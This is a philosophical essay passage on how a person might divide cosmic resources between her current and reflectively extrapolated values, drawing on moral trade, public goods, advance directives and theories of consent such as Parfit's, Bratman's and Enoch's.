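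Unfortunately, this method favors the more stubborn side. If the present Mara claims a weight of 0.99 for her own values and the extrapolated Mara still claims only 0.9 for hers, the weight on current values approaches 0.91. If both claim everything, the method never settles, and whichever Mara is in charge at the top gets the whole share.

They could instead choose as if neither knew which Mara she was. But they would have to assume some probability of being each one, and those probabilities would act as weights. Equal probabilities aren't necessarily neutral, because if five extrapolation procedures each produce a different Mara, the present one has a probability of one in six.

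The simplest way to stop the regress is to let the present Mara decide, since she is the only one who can act. This is close to Carlsmith's view that people eventually have to choose without a better version of themselves to consult. She can limit her bias by deciding how to measure connection before she finds out what each extrapolated Mara wants. But if she reflects, each later Mara will become the present one and might choose new weights. Pettigrew compares such changes to paying for a ticket to one musical in the morning and then paying to swap it for another in the afternoon. He doesn't think this is irrational, but Mara could waste a lot of resources if she keeps converting towns into mirrors. She could avoid that by fixing the weights now, but then her earliest self would have the final say.

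If Mara's current values saturate within a few galaxies, the best reserve hardly depends on the weights. The two Maras could then settle on seven galaxies without agreeing on the weights or deciding who was right, provided they accepted the formula's scale. If both sets of values are linear, they can't avoid deciding who is right, and the present Mara has to choose or find another reason to compromise.

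## How the two sub-shares can work against each other

Suppose Mara appoints a manager for each sub-share. One uses his galaxies to serve her current values, and the other uses hers to serve Mara's extrapolated values. The managers may try to influence the same people, object to each other's projects, or try to change each other's minds. The split may therefore need further rules, which would be unnecessary if neither manager cared what the other did.

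### Spending to undo each other

Mara's neighbours haven't decided what to do with their own galaxies. The town manager spends 100 galaxies encouraging them to build towns, and the mirror manager spends 100 encouraging them to build mirrors. The two campaigns are equally effective, so the neighbours do what they would have done anyway. Both managers would rather have spent those 200 galaxies on hospitals.

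Sensible managers could still end up here, as the Procreation case from Kaczmarek and colleagues shows. Jane's gifts to a fertility charity and a contraception charity would cancel out, though on both of her views funding malaria nets is better than achieving nothing. Each view has a representative who controls half the money. By her own view, the representative who favours fertility adds 5 points if she spends her half on the fertility charity and only 1.5 if she spends it on nets, whatever the other representative does. The other reasons the same way, so they waste the fortune. Parfit called this an Each-We Dilemma, because each of them does the best they can individually and together they do worse. They need a binding agreement, since neither has made a mistake that knowing the other's preferences would correct.

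Funding the nets would also be wrong on both of Jane's views, because each view implies that another option is better. Kaczmarek and colleagues still think she should fund them. Mara would have to accept something similar about the hospitals, which are not the best option under either set of values.

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) describes two colleagues who plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a gun-control campaign, but agree to give both sums to Oxfam instead. The deal doesn't require the two sides to be evenly matched. If one of them had planned to give $10,000, they could redirect $1,000 each and leave $9,000 for the campaign. If each believes that their own side uses money twice as well, each thinks the two $1,000 gifts would have the same net effect as giving $500 to their own side. They should still agree if each thinks a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam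 as it does with their own side.

Mara's managers probably wouldn't be evenly matched, because the mirror manager has better advice. If her campaign is ten times as effective per galaxy, 10 of her galaxies cancel 100 of his, so they should withdraw galaxies at that ratio. The town manager may find this hard to accept. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, asks why opposed charities don't cancel their donations, and suggests that the less effective side may not want to admit its weakness by accepting a ratio other than one-to-one. In 2012, the website Repledge planned to match donations to the two main American political parties and send the matched money to charity, but it closed before making any trades, presumably for legal reasons.

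Mara appoints both managers, so she can use a simpler remedy and forbid them to spend anything on undoing each other's work. The stronger manager loses the net gain she would have made from the conflict, but nobody has to negotiate a ratio.

### Objecting to what the other part builds

Suppose the mirrors horrify the present Mara because part of each machine looks to her like a mind in distress. By her current values, a fully satisfying set of towns is worth 1 point, and each galaxy of mirrors subtracts 0.002. With ten galaxies of towns and 990 of mirrors, she scores about −0.98, which is worse than if nobody had used the share. Doubling the reserve to 20 galaxies raises her score by only 0.02.

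The mirror manager may object to the towns just as strongly. If the woods around them are full of animals that starve or get eaten, she may regard the reserve as a serious wrong, even though the nearest mirror is millions of light years away. Moving the two projects further apart helps when they interfere physically, but it doesn't resolve the objections of someone who cares about what happens anywhere in the universe.

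A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* called this the real challenge for any plan to divide the universe. One person may see nature as full of suffering, while another thinks living in a fully AI-managed environment would be torture. The author replied that people with the first view usually care about the total amount of suffering, so distant galaxies matter far more to them than Earth does. They might also accept an offset. In an example from Ord, Alex wants to fly to Paris but worries about climate change, so he pays to offset twice the carbon. The town manager could likewise keep his woods and pay to prevent twice as much suffering elsewhere. But the author had no good answer for someone whose values score −1 if there is any suffering on Earth and 0 otherwise, since preventing suffering elsewhere wouldn't change that score.

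Some people also have strong views about how everyone else should live. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a framework in which people could try to build their own utopias without injuring other people's attempts. Econlib's *Subversive Innovation* discusses the people he called "imperialistic utopians", who want to force everyone into one kind of community. If Mara thinks everyone ought to live in a town, her current values are imperialistic in this sense, and no reserve will satisfy them.

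Giving each manager full control over their own galaxies can also lead to outcomes that everyone likes less than some alternative. Sen showed that rights to such control can have this result, as Chang (2000) explains in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*. Sen's example in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* is a person's right to have pink walls even if most people would prefer them white.

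Mara's managers could face the same problem over a single disturbing machine. The town manager would prefer that nobody build it, but if somebody must, he wants it in his own galaxies, where he can keep people away from it. The mirror manager would most like it in the town manager's galaxies, where she thinks it would do the townspeople good. She would rather have it in her own galaxies than not have it at all. He refuses to build it and she builds it in hers, though both would have preferred it in his. They can fix this with a contract, but he then gives up his right to keep the machine out of his galaxies.

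The best remedy is often to change the details that cause the objection. Tomasik imagines deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to end suffering in the wild, competing for control of the future. Each side has a 50% chance of winning everything, which it values at 100 points, so its expected value is 50 points. They could agree to remove the 60% of suffering animals that the ecologists care about least, such as many insects, while keeping some of every species and adding lifelike robots that don't suffer. Tomasik supposes each side would value this compromise at about 60 points. The town manager could similarly keep the woods and the birdsong but change how the animals live and die.

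The managers should be careful about what they offer each other. Tomasik reports that offering people money to violate a sacred value makes them less willing to compromise, but that they are more willing to trade one sacred thing for another. If the mirror manager wants permission for something that horrifies Mara, a promise never to touch her home town would probably work better than an offer of extra galaxies.

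Trade also favours the manager with more galaxies. Suppose that removing the part that looks like distress would make the mirrors 1% less valuable, which is equivalent to losing 9.9 galaxies. The town manager has ten. He would rationally give up 9.9 of them to have that part removed, because by Mara's current values, having hardly any towns is better than having all the towns and the horror. If Mara had ruled out that part before dividing the share, he would have kept all ten, and the mirrors would have lost the same 1% of their value. The mirror manager, by contrast, could easily give up enough galaxies to get the woods changed.

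So limits that Mara sets at the start are especially important for the smaller sub-share. They also prevent threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine Alice threatening to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her some of his resources. Scrupulous people could lose most of what they own this way even if nobody carried out a threat. If Mara has already ruled out cruelty, neither manager can demand resources in exchange for refraining from it.

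But Mara could easily set too many limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a majority might ban things it doesn't value much but a minority values highly. Mara doesn't understand the mirrors, so if she bans everything about them that disturbs her, she may ban whatever makes them worth building. It would be safer to ban only harms she can describe, such as creating minds that suffer.

### Underfunding what both parts value

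The managers may also neglect something they both care about. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a 2026 essay by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, discusses things that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever provides them. In its main example, each of a million people owns a galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something everyone values, such as happy civilizations. Each person values a galaxy of happy civilizations only a thousandth as much as a galaxy of their own simulations, so people acting alone all choose simulations. If everyone chooses happy civilizations instead, there are a million galaxies of them, and each person is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

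Suppose *N* owners have equal shares, and each values a galaxy of the shared good *m* times as much as a galaxy of their private good. They all benefit from switching to the shared good together if *mN* is greater than 1. Mara's share has only two managers, so *m* has to be more than one half. If each manager has 500 galaxies and values private projects at 10 points per galaxy, acting alone gives each 5,000 points. Pooling all 1,000 galaxies in a shared project would give each manager 4,000 points if both value it at 4 points per galaxy, and 6,000 if both value it at 6.

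The threshold is still one half when the sub-shares are unequal, as long as both sets of values are linear. Suppose the town manager has 10 galaxies, the mirror manager has 990, and each puts 10 into a shared project worth 6 points per galaxy to each of them. The town manager's score rises from 100 to 120, and the mirror manager's rises from 9,900 to 9,920. If the project were worth only 4 points per galaxy, no combination of contributions would benefit both.

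So the argument is much weaker when there are only two owners. Two managers can at most double what each gets, and only if they find a project that each values as much as its own private favourite. Project B, the hybrid, is nearly that good, but the managers couldn't justify funding a hybrid that both valued only slightly.

However, two managers can cooperate much more easily than a million people. An appendix to the Forethought essay models 1,000 people who can each promise $1 to a shared good, and who pay only if at least 900 of them sign. If the deal succeeds, each signer gets benefits worth $9 to them. In the model, the deal still has only about a 33% chance of success, because everyone is tempted to let the others pay. Requiring all 1,000 signatures would remove the temptation, but a single refusal would end the deal. Mara's managers can require both signatures, so neither can hope that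 the other will contribute alone, and Mara can replace a manager who refuses for no good reason.

The case for pooling is also stronger if Mara's current values saturate. Suppose the town manager has 500 galaxies but needs only ten. He has almost no private use for the other 490, so he would put them into a shared project even if it were worth very little per galaxy. An oversized reserve is less wasteful, then, if the two sets of values share some concern.

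The managers might not respond to incentives in this way, though. According to the essay, people today rarely give a larger part of their income to charity when they learn that charities are more effective than they had thought. They behave as if they set aside fixed fractions of their income for moral and personal spending. One explanation is that each person contains two sub-agents who bargain, which under some assumptions leads to fixed fractions whatever things cost. If the town manager always puts 20% of his galaxies into shared projects, an offer to match his contributions won't increase them, so Mara would have to require a larger contribution.

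Mara is also one owner among many, so the argument applies to her too. If a million owners each care a little about ending some distant misery, both of her managers should want to join a common fund. But the Forethought appendix points out that people could avoid paying by changing their values first, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Mara could do this by leaving the shared concern out of the instructions for her reserve. Organizers could promise to ask everyone who had ever cared, but then owners and organizers might race to commit first. The essay favors, for now, a government that taxes people to pay for shared goods. Under a tax on the whole share, Mara would owe the same amount however she divided it.

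### Places or periods

Mara could divide the share by time instead of place. Her current values might govern all 1,000 galaxies for the first million years, and her extrapolated values after that. If the galaxies remain usable for a trillion years, her current values get a millionth of the total. A permanent reserve of ten galaxies takes up a hundredth, or 10,000 times as much, so the division by time looks much better by her extrapolated values.

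The difficulty comes at the end of the first period. An appendix to *Stratified Utopia* imagines someone arriving to announce that the million years are over and that it is time to convert the inhabitants into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. People who had lived earlier would have had good lives, but those alive at the deadline would lose everything, including every sacred site. The paper observes that ordinary attachments can be long-term without being scope-sensitive. Mara, for example, may want her home town to last without wanting a second one.

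The towns could prepare by having no children in the last century, so that nobody would be alive to convert. That would avoid the violence, but the towns would still end. The town manager would also have little reason to leave the galaxies in good condition, and he would have a million years to fortify them. The mirror manager would control nothing until the deadline, so she couldn't make him leave.

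Time limits work better for things that Mara only wants soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people who want resources early can trade with people who don't mind waiting. If Mara cared only about herself and the people she knows, a few centuries might be enough. Time limits also help with sharing equipment. In another of Ord's cases, two people would achieve more by working together every Sunday, but each prefers their own project, so they agree to alternate between the two. Mara's managers could take turns with a fleet of construction machines in the same way. The finished towns stay where they are when the fleet moves on, so there is no handover problem.

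Dividing by place avoids the deadline but makes it hard to check that each manager keeps to the agreement. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, which is 110 million light years across. A message from the most distant galaxies would take 55 million years to reach the congress, and the reply would take another 55 million. If we ignore the expansion of space, that allows about 10,000 exchanges in a trillion years. The managers of distant galaxies might also destroy any inspectors who came to check on them.

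Tomasik concludes that the division would be easiest to settle before the first probes leave. The sides could take separate regions, or they could agree on a "compromise payload" and send the same mixture everywhere. For Mara, the second option would mean using 1% of every galaxy for towns instead of the whole of ten galaxies. The managers could then watch each other closely, and neither would gain by expanding faster. But the townspeople would live beside the mirrors, which would make them much harder to protect from interference or persuasion. Since Mara loves particular places, ten whole galaxies around her home seem better, with the rest left untouched until her reflection is complete.

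### Values that drift

The town manager also has to know whether to serve Mara's values as they were at the split or as they change. Suppose he follows her changing values, and she loses 10% of her remaining attachment to towns each century. After 1,000 years she has 35% of her original attachment left, and after 5,000 years about 0.5%. He would gradually redirect the reserve toward her new values without anyone having decided to abolish it. If she created the reserve to protect against bad reflection, it would fail when her reflection went badly.

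Fixing her values at the split causes a different problem, because the manager might have to keep building towns for simulated people long after Mara had discovered that they feel nothing. His instructions should therefore fix only her ultimate goals and let him correct factual mistakes, though her goals are sometimes hard to separate from her factual beliefs.

Since Mara's current values saturate quickly, she can follow both rules. She could have five of the ten galaxies follow her original instructions and five follow her values as they change. With a saturation scale of one galaxy, five galaxies satisfy her original values to more than 99%. If she changes for the better, she wastes only the five galaxies that follow the original instructions.

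However, fixed instructions may not hold for long. Tomasik doubts that anyone could reliably preserve the goals of complex agents that keep learning for billions of years, and expects galaxies out of contact with each other to diverge and perhaps come into conflict. *Stratified Utopia* discusses Robin Hanson's argument that competition will eventually favour whoever plans furthest ahead. If some towns want to expand and others are content, the expanding towns could come to dominate the reserve even if nobody changed their mind. To prevent this, Mara would have to limit how fast towns can grow, which many residents might reasonably resent.

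### Persuasion, buy-outs and firewalls

The mirror manager could also try to persuade the town manager to give up his galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that some ideas might be so potent that a person who merely considered them would be likely to adopt them, and that some of these might also discourage later changes of mind. If the mirror manager found such an idea, the town manager would hand over the reserve voluntarily, without either of them breaking a rule.

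A buy-out can go wrong even if both managers are honest about what they will do. Ord describes Victoria, who gives 1% of her income to fight poverty in exchange for Paul becoming a vegetarian. She has to trust that he will keep his promise, and also that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Suppose the mirror manager offers to protect Mara's home town forever in return for five galaxies. If Mara's extrapolated values would have led her to protect it anyway, the town manager will have given up the galaxies for nothing. The mirror manager may know this, but the town manager has no way to find out. A court couldn't help him, because she would be keeping the contract.

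Mara could let the town manager sell surplus galaxies but never the last five. He would then have to refuse some good offers, but any bad bargain would lose less than 1% of what the reserve is worth by her current values.

*Stratified Utopia* proposes a stronger protection, an information firewall that keeps people in the inner regions from learning about the outer ones. The firewall is meant to preserve the character of ordinary life, since people might find it hard to care about small things if they knew what was happening in distant galaxies. It would also stop outsiders from offering trades, presenting arguments or making their existence known.

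The author admits that this is unfair to the people inside, who would have worse lives by most measures of welfare and wouldn't know that they had an alternative. The proposed solution is to move people to an outer region when they die, if they would endorse this on reflection, or to copy them during their lives so that one copy stays and another leaves. But then someone has to work out what each person in the towns would endorse on reflection, and Mara created the reserve partly because she doubted that kind of reasoning.

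A complete firewall would also block useful information, such as that a star is about to explode or that the simulated townspeople feel nothing. A partial firewall could let through verified facts while blocking offers and arguments. Even so, the mirror manager could mislead people with true facts, for example by accurately reporting every misery in the towns and nothing good. It would be safer to let the town manager choose the questions and have an independent investigator answer them.

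No firewall would stop the present Mara from objecting to the mirrors. If she cares about what they contain, keeping her ignorant doesn't make the outcome better by her values.

### Trade, limits and a neutral executor

Each remedy takes some independence away from the managers.

| Remedy | Most useful for | What the managers give up |
|---|---|---|
| Binding trades | Opposed campaigns and shared projects | Only what they agree to, though the poorer or less informed manager may agree to too much |
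| Limits set at the split | Horrors, threats and buy-outs | Some uses of their own galaxies, even uses that both might later want |
| A neutral executor | Broken agreements, drift and misleading information | Privacy and the final say in disputes |

Trade leaves the managers the most freedom, but they may have little to offer each other. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two people who both value worship but disagree about which god to worship. Either could probably gain more by trading with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper. If Mara still loved towns after reflection but had completely different ideas about how to build them, her managers might have less to trade than if one wanted towns and the other wanted mirrors.

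A manager may also prefer a gamble to a peaceful division. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If the value of mirrors grew the same way, 500 galaxies of them would be worth only a quarter as much as 1,000, and the mirror manager would rather toss a coin for the whole share than accept half. A contract for an equal split would need strong enforcement, because she would always be tempted to gamble instead.

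A neutral executor could provide that enforcement. It could use a method Ord suggests for moral trades between people, in which both sides deposit something they lose if they cheat. Suppose the mirror manager could gain the equivalent of 20 galaxies by secretly breaking a limit, and the executor has a one-in-four chance of catching her. She would need to deposit more than 80 galaxies for cheating to be a bad bet. She has 990 galaxies, so she could deposit that much. A town manager with ten couldn't, so the executor would have to inspect him more often instead.

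If Mara wants the reserve as insurance, the executor should inspect and enforce but have no power to decide what either manager builds. An executor who ran everything could choose the hybrid, stop wasteful campaigns and fund shared projects without negotiation. But if that executor had a 5% chance of becoming corrupt, Mara would have a 5% chance of losing the whole share. With two independent managers who each carried the same risk, she would have nearly a 10% chance of losing one sub-share but only a 0.25% chance of losing both.

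## Whether a split is consent, compromise or neither

An executor can make both managers keep to the split whether or not anyone agreed to it. Suppose ten galaxies go to towns and 990 to mirrors. Mara may have chosen this division herself, she may have negotiated it with someone who represented her extrapolated values, or whoever hands out the galaxies may have fixed it before she heard of it. The same towns and mirrors would get built in each case, but Mara would have more reason to complain in some cases than in others.

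Actual consent is an act by which a person permits others to treat her or her property in ways that would otherwise wrong her. Hypothetical consent is what she would agree to under conditions that don't hold, such as being awake or better informed. In a compromise, each side knowingly accepts less than it claims. One person can consent alone, and may get everything she wants, but a compromise needs at least two sides.

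### Agreeing to what one cannot understand

If Mara sets up the split, she clearly consents to the towns. She may not be able to consent to the mirrors, because she doesn't know what they are for. Doctors are supposed to explain a treatment's risks and benefits before asking patients to agree to it. The usual justification is that people who decide in ignorance have less control over their own lives. Taylor rejects this justification in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, arguing that neither ignorance nor false belief makes a decision less autonomous. On that view, Mara's choice can be fully her own even though she doesn't know what the mirrors are for.

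This is easier to accept when someone is ignorant than when they have been deceived. Mara knows that she doesn't understand the mirrors and can take that into account. If the mirror manager had falsely told her that the mirrors were an unusual kind of town, she would have agreed to something other than what she got.

People also agree to procedures whose results they can't foresee. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, suggests that someone who accepts an arbitrator's authority may give the arbitrator the power to create new duties for them. Arbitration would be useless if the losing side had to agree again to every ruling. Mara can similarly agree to use 990 galaxies for whatever the extrapolation procedure recommends. But an arbitrator who takes a bribe, or who rules on a matter outside the dispute, has gone beyond what the two sides accepted. Mara's agreement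 likewise covers only the procedure she approved, run as described, and only the questions she handed over.

It may also matter who starts the procedure. When philosophers tell stories about mad surgeons who alter someone's memories or character, readers tend to feel that the original person has gone. Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, attributes part of this feeling to the fact that somebody else made the change. A coward who takes medicine because he wants to be brave can change a great deal and still be himself. If Mara chooses the extrapolation and helps to direct it, then on Korsgaard's view she can be the author of the values she ends up with, however strange they are. She is much less their author if she only agrees once at the start and a million years of changes follow, and she isn't their author at all if a model predicts them while she carries on as before.

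### The young Russian

If Mara does live through the extrapolation, she is also making decisions about galaxies that a later Mara may want. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a similar case. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

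Most people think that someone of sound mind can release another person from a promise made to them. If a smoker asks a friend never to give him cigarettes and later begs for one, the friend can refuse because addiction impairs the smoker's judgment. The Russian's judgment is not impaired, so if his wife still feels bound, she must think that she made the promise to the young man and that her middle-aged husband is no longer him in the relevant sense. Parfit finds this understandable. He thinks we can describe a life as a series of selves, much as we divide a country's history into periods, because psychological connection can weaken over time.

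Mara's reserve could work like the Russian's document. She would tell the town manager to keep the ten galaxies even if she later asked for them back. She would do this because she wants to preserve her goals, but that doesn't settle whether she has the right to.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that Parfit's principles also undermine the gift. Parfit finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves, even if they promise on behalf of "all my later selves". But if the middle-aged Russian is a different self, the young one has signed away somebody else's inheritance. Beck adds that the wife will have changed over twenty years too, so she may no longer owe what her younger self promised. The husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, character traits and projects, and should therefore keep some of his right to release her.

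Beck's objection depends partly on timing, because the Russian signs before he inherits. If he had already owned the land and given it to the peasants that day, his later self might regret it but could hardly claim that the land had been his. For the same reason, Mara has a clearer right to reserve galaxies she already holds than galaxies that will arrive after she has changed. If she gets 500 now and 500 in a thousand years, she can take the whole reserve of ten from the first batch and leave the second entirely to the later Mara.

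The Russian could also have given away only half of the land. Whichever of his selves had the right to decide would then have lost only half of what it was entitled to. A split can limit the loss from being wrong about which self has authority, but it doesn't settle which one does.

### Advance directives

Doctors face a similar conflict when patients leave instructions for a time when they can no longer decide for themselves. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) recounts a case that the philosopher Ronald Dworkin made famous. A medical student met Margo, who had advanced dementia and was one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asks us to imagine that before her illness, Margo had signed a directive refusing all but palliative care if she ever developed dementia. If she now catches a treatable infection, her doctors have to choose between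 following her instructions and prolonging her happy life.

Dworkin thought doctors should follow Margo's earlier instructions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains, he distinguished an interest in having good experiences from an interest in having what one cares about come true. For example, it makes sense to preserve a dead sailor's beloved boat for his sake, though he will never see it. Dworkin thought Margo's interest in avoiding a life she considered degrading likewise survives, because she can no longer form new convictions to replace it. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that decisions can affect only the present and future, so doctors should do what is best for the patient in front of them. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued that patients who still value things, such as their families, have authority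 over their treatment even if they are too confused to act on those values without help.

Dworkin gives the earlier Margo authority because the later one has lost important abilities. The extrapolated Mara would have gained such abilities, so if greater abilities gave one self authority over another, she should govern the present Mara. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock consider cases where a patient changes so much that she becomes a different individual. They think the earlier individual has something like a property right over a successor who is no longer a person, but that controlling a successor who is still a person would violate that successor's rights. The extrapolated Mara would surely be a person, so their argument gives the present Mara no right to control her.

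Reserving ten galaxies for towns is more like writing an ordinary will than like Margo's directive, which determines what happens to the later Margo's own body and whether she lives. Parents who leave part of their money to charity may disappoint their children, but they don't control their children's lives. An order that the later Mara must never revise her values would be much more like Margo's directive, and much harder to justify.

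Some philosophers would give Mara wider authority than this. *Consent for others* describes the "extension view", on which a person's right to make decisions about their own life covers all of their future. If this view is correct, Mara can reserve galaxies from the second batch too. The view is most plausible when the later self is recognizably the same person, and becomes less plausible as the connection between the earlier and later selves weakens.

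### Evidence from people who bind or correct themselves

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin studied people who could choose to restrict their later selves. Working with a bank in the Philippines, they offered 710 randomly chosen clients a savings account that locked up their money until they reached a date or an amount they had picked, and 202 (28%) opened one. After a year, the average balance of all 710 had risen by 81 percentage points more than that of a control group.

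So a substantial minority of people want to restrict their own later choices, and doing so can work. But a client who wants the money early probably still cares about the school fees or the new roof they were saving for. That client is more like Parfit's smoker than the Russian, because the lock protects a goal that the earlier and later selves share.

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which rules of rational choice they wanted their decisions to follow, such as the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Participants then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the rule.

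This was a very small extrapolation, and the participants consented to it, since they could see the conflict and decide how to resolve it. But the rules only required them to be consistent, and someone can be consistent while wanting nothing but towns or nothing but mirrors. Neither experiment followed people through a change in their basic values. We therefore can't tell from the bank clients whether a later self with different values would accept the earlier self's restrictions, or from the lottery choices whether people would accept new goals as readily as they accept corrections.

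### Whether there is anyone to compromise with

Mara might call the split a compromise with her extrapolated self. The philosopher Edward McClennen hoped to find fair terms for a bargain between a person's selves at different times. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, objects that such selves can't bargain, because the earlier one won't be around to respond if the later one breaks the deal. Suppose the present Mara gives up 990 galaxies in return for a promise that her home will be safe. By the time the later Mara has to keep the promise, the present Mara will be gone. An executor could enforce the promise, but the later Mara wasn't there to accept the terms.

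If nobody ever goes through the extrapolation, the later Mara never exists. She can't make a claim or knowingly accept less than she asked for, and Mara can't wrong her by leaving her nothing, because nobody will go without. The split may still be a sensible hedge, but it isn't a compromise, because there is no second party to agree to it. The moral parliament and the Nash bargaining solution don't change this, since here they are ways for one person to make up her mind, and the parliament's imaginary delegates can't actually agree to anything.

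Mara could appoint a living advocate to speak for her extrapolated values. Courts have two standards for surrogates who decide for patients, and the advocate would struggle to apply either. Under substituted judgment, a surrogate uses the patient's past values and decisions to work out what the patient would have chosen. The usual view is that this can't work for people who have never been able to make such decisions, because they have left nothing to work from. The extrapolated Mara has left nothing either, apart from a model's predictions about her. Under the other standard, the surrogate acts in the patient's best interests, which traditionally means general goods such as comfort and freedom from pain, and these may have nothing to do with mirrors.

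Mara could speak for the extrapolated side herself, but she has a stake in the outcome, and asking each side to propose the weights leads back to the regress. An independent advocate with a well-tested model would probably do better, and could at least stop Mara from claiming that her extrapolated self would be content with whatever she likes now. But the advocate would make concessions on behalf of someone who can't approve them or replace the advocate.

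A compromise also requires each side to give up something it wants. If Mara's current values saturate within ten galaxies, she gives up almost nothing she cares about, so the split is hardly a compromise on her side. If her current values were linear, it would be a painful compromise, because she would lose 99% of what she could have had.

Bratman offers a better model than a bargain. He compares a person's activity over time to people acting together, as when several generations build a cathedral. The first builders lay foundations and expect others to continue, and later builders follow the plans they inherited even though they can't influence the dead. Mara could likewise leave 990 galaxies untouched for her later self, who would keep the towns partly because the present Mara had planned them.

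For this to work, the later Mara has to take up the plan willingly. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he couldn't follow the sirens' song. Bratman says that Ulysses managed himself over time but didn't govern himself, because the ropes stopped him from acting on his own judgment when the sirens called. If the executor is all that keeps the later Mara from demolishing the towns, she is in the same position as Ulysses.

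Bratman would also ask how Mara would feel about the plan afterwards. He contrasts resisting a drink at a party, which people are later glad they did, with a puzzle from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. In the puzzle, someone wins a large prize by deciding to drink an unpleasant toxin, and already has the prize when the time comes to drink. Drinking the toxin then would bring only sickness and regret, so Bratman doesn't count it as self-governance. If the later Mara would be glad to have kept her old home, keeping the reserve is like resisting the drink. If she would see the reserve as ten wasted galaxies, keeping it is more like drinking the toxin, though the loss would be small.

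### A split that someone else fixes

Now suppose an outside allocator sets aside ten galaxies for towns and 990 for mirrors without asking Mara. When she complains, the allocator says that she would have agreed if she had thought about it long enough.

The best-known reply to arguments of this kind is Dworkin's criticism of the philosopher John Rawls, who had based principles of justice on a hypothetical contract. Dworkin said that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract at all, even a weak one. Enoch applies the point to consent. Consent is a power, and a power has no effect until someone uses it, so it isn't enough that someone would have consented under other conditions.

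A second objection is that hypothetical consent adds no justification even when it seems relevant. If Mara would agree to the mirrors because they are valuable, then their value justifies building them, and the allocator doesn't need to mention her agreement.

Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can matter despite both objections. Suppose an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion and would accept it if she were awake. She might accept because she fears death, loves her family, or wants to finish a philosophy paper. Her doctor doesn't need to know which, so her hypothetical consent can matter separately from her reasons for it.

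Enoch's answer to Dworkin depends on why actual consent matters. Sometimes it protects people from having their lives run against their deepest commitments, a concern he calls non-alienation. At other times it gives them the final say, which he calls sovereignty. In his example, he asks for the salt at dinner, and his daughter won't pass it because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but it is his dinner, and it makes no difference what he would have decided under other conditions. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for non-alienation, but never the concern for sovereignty.

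Enoch illustrates non-alienation with two more unconscious patients, both of whom would refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is afraid of needles and wishes he weren't. The other is a Christian Scientist whose religion forbids the transfusion and is central to who she is. Enoch thinks doctors may treat the first patient, but that treating the second is at least more troubling. What the patients would want if they were fully rational doesn't explain the difference, because the second case still seems worse even if we suppose that both would then accept the blood.

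This is a serious problem for the allocator. On Enoch's account, hypothetical consent counts when the imagined conditions bring out the commitments a person identifies with. The extrapolation might instead remove Mara's love of home. Her extrapolated self's approval would then be like that of a Christian Scientist who had become rational enough to abandon her religion, and wouldn't show that the present Mara's life was going as she wanted.

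So the reserve softens the imposition, because leaving ten galaxies for towns respects Mara's deepest commitment, which leaving none would override. But it doesn't give her the final say. Enoch mentions a case from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Mara could likewise resent the allocator for not asking, even if she would have chosen exactly ten and 990 herself.

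Increasing the reserve from ten galaxies to 500 wouldn't make up for the lack of consent. If her current values saturate, the extra galaxies would hardly make her better off. If they are linear, the larger reserve would compensate her generously, but that isn't the same as having her permission. Someone who takes your car and leaves twice its price in the driveway has made you richer without your consent.

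Giving Mara control would help more. Enoch argues in a later article that the more control people have over their lives, the more autonomous those lives are. By that standard, 500 galaxies that she can use as she likes are worth far more than 500 that the allocator has earmarked for towns. She might also be better off with a reserve of ten that she has a century to change than with a fixed reserve of 500.

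The allocator could reply that the galaxies were never Mara's. If they belong to the allocator, the split is a gift with conditions, and she consents to the conditions by accepting it (though her consent doesn't mean much if she would otherwise get nothing). If everyone has a claim to the future's resources and the allocator only distributes them, the conditions restrict something she was already owed.

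### When the party is a town

Korsgaard distinguishes a nation, which has a shared history, from a state, whose members have adopted a way of settling disputes and making decisions together. Only a state can act as a single agent. If the party to a split is a town of 1,000 people who have lived in the same place for a long time but never adopted a way of deciding together, the town can't consent to the split as a group, although each resident can consent individually.

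Suppose 600 residents want to divide the town's 1,000 galaxies equally between towns and mirrors, 300 want only towns, and 100 want only mirrors. Under a constitution everyone has accepted, the majority can choose the equal split. The other 400 have consented to the voting procedure, though not to this result. Without such a constitution, 600 people are imposing a split on 400. The town could avoid this by letting each resident direct one galaxy. Towns would get 600 galaxies and mirrors 400, and nobody would have overruled anyone. This wouldn't work for things the residents can't divide, such as the old town square.

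A group can also reach a real compromise, because the 300 and the 100 both exist and each side can knowingly accept less than it wants. But the 100 who favour mirrors aren't extrapolated selves. They are people who trust reflection now, and its results might horrify them as much as anyone.

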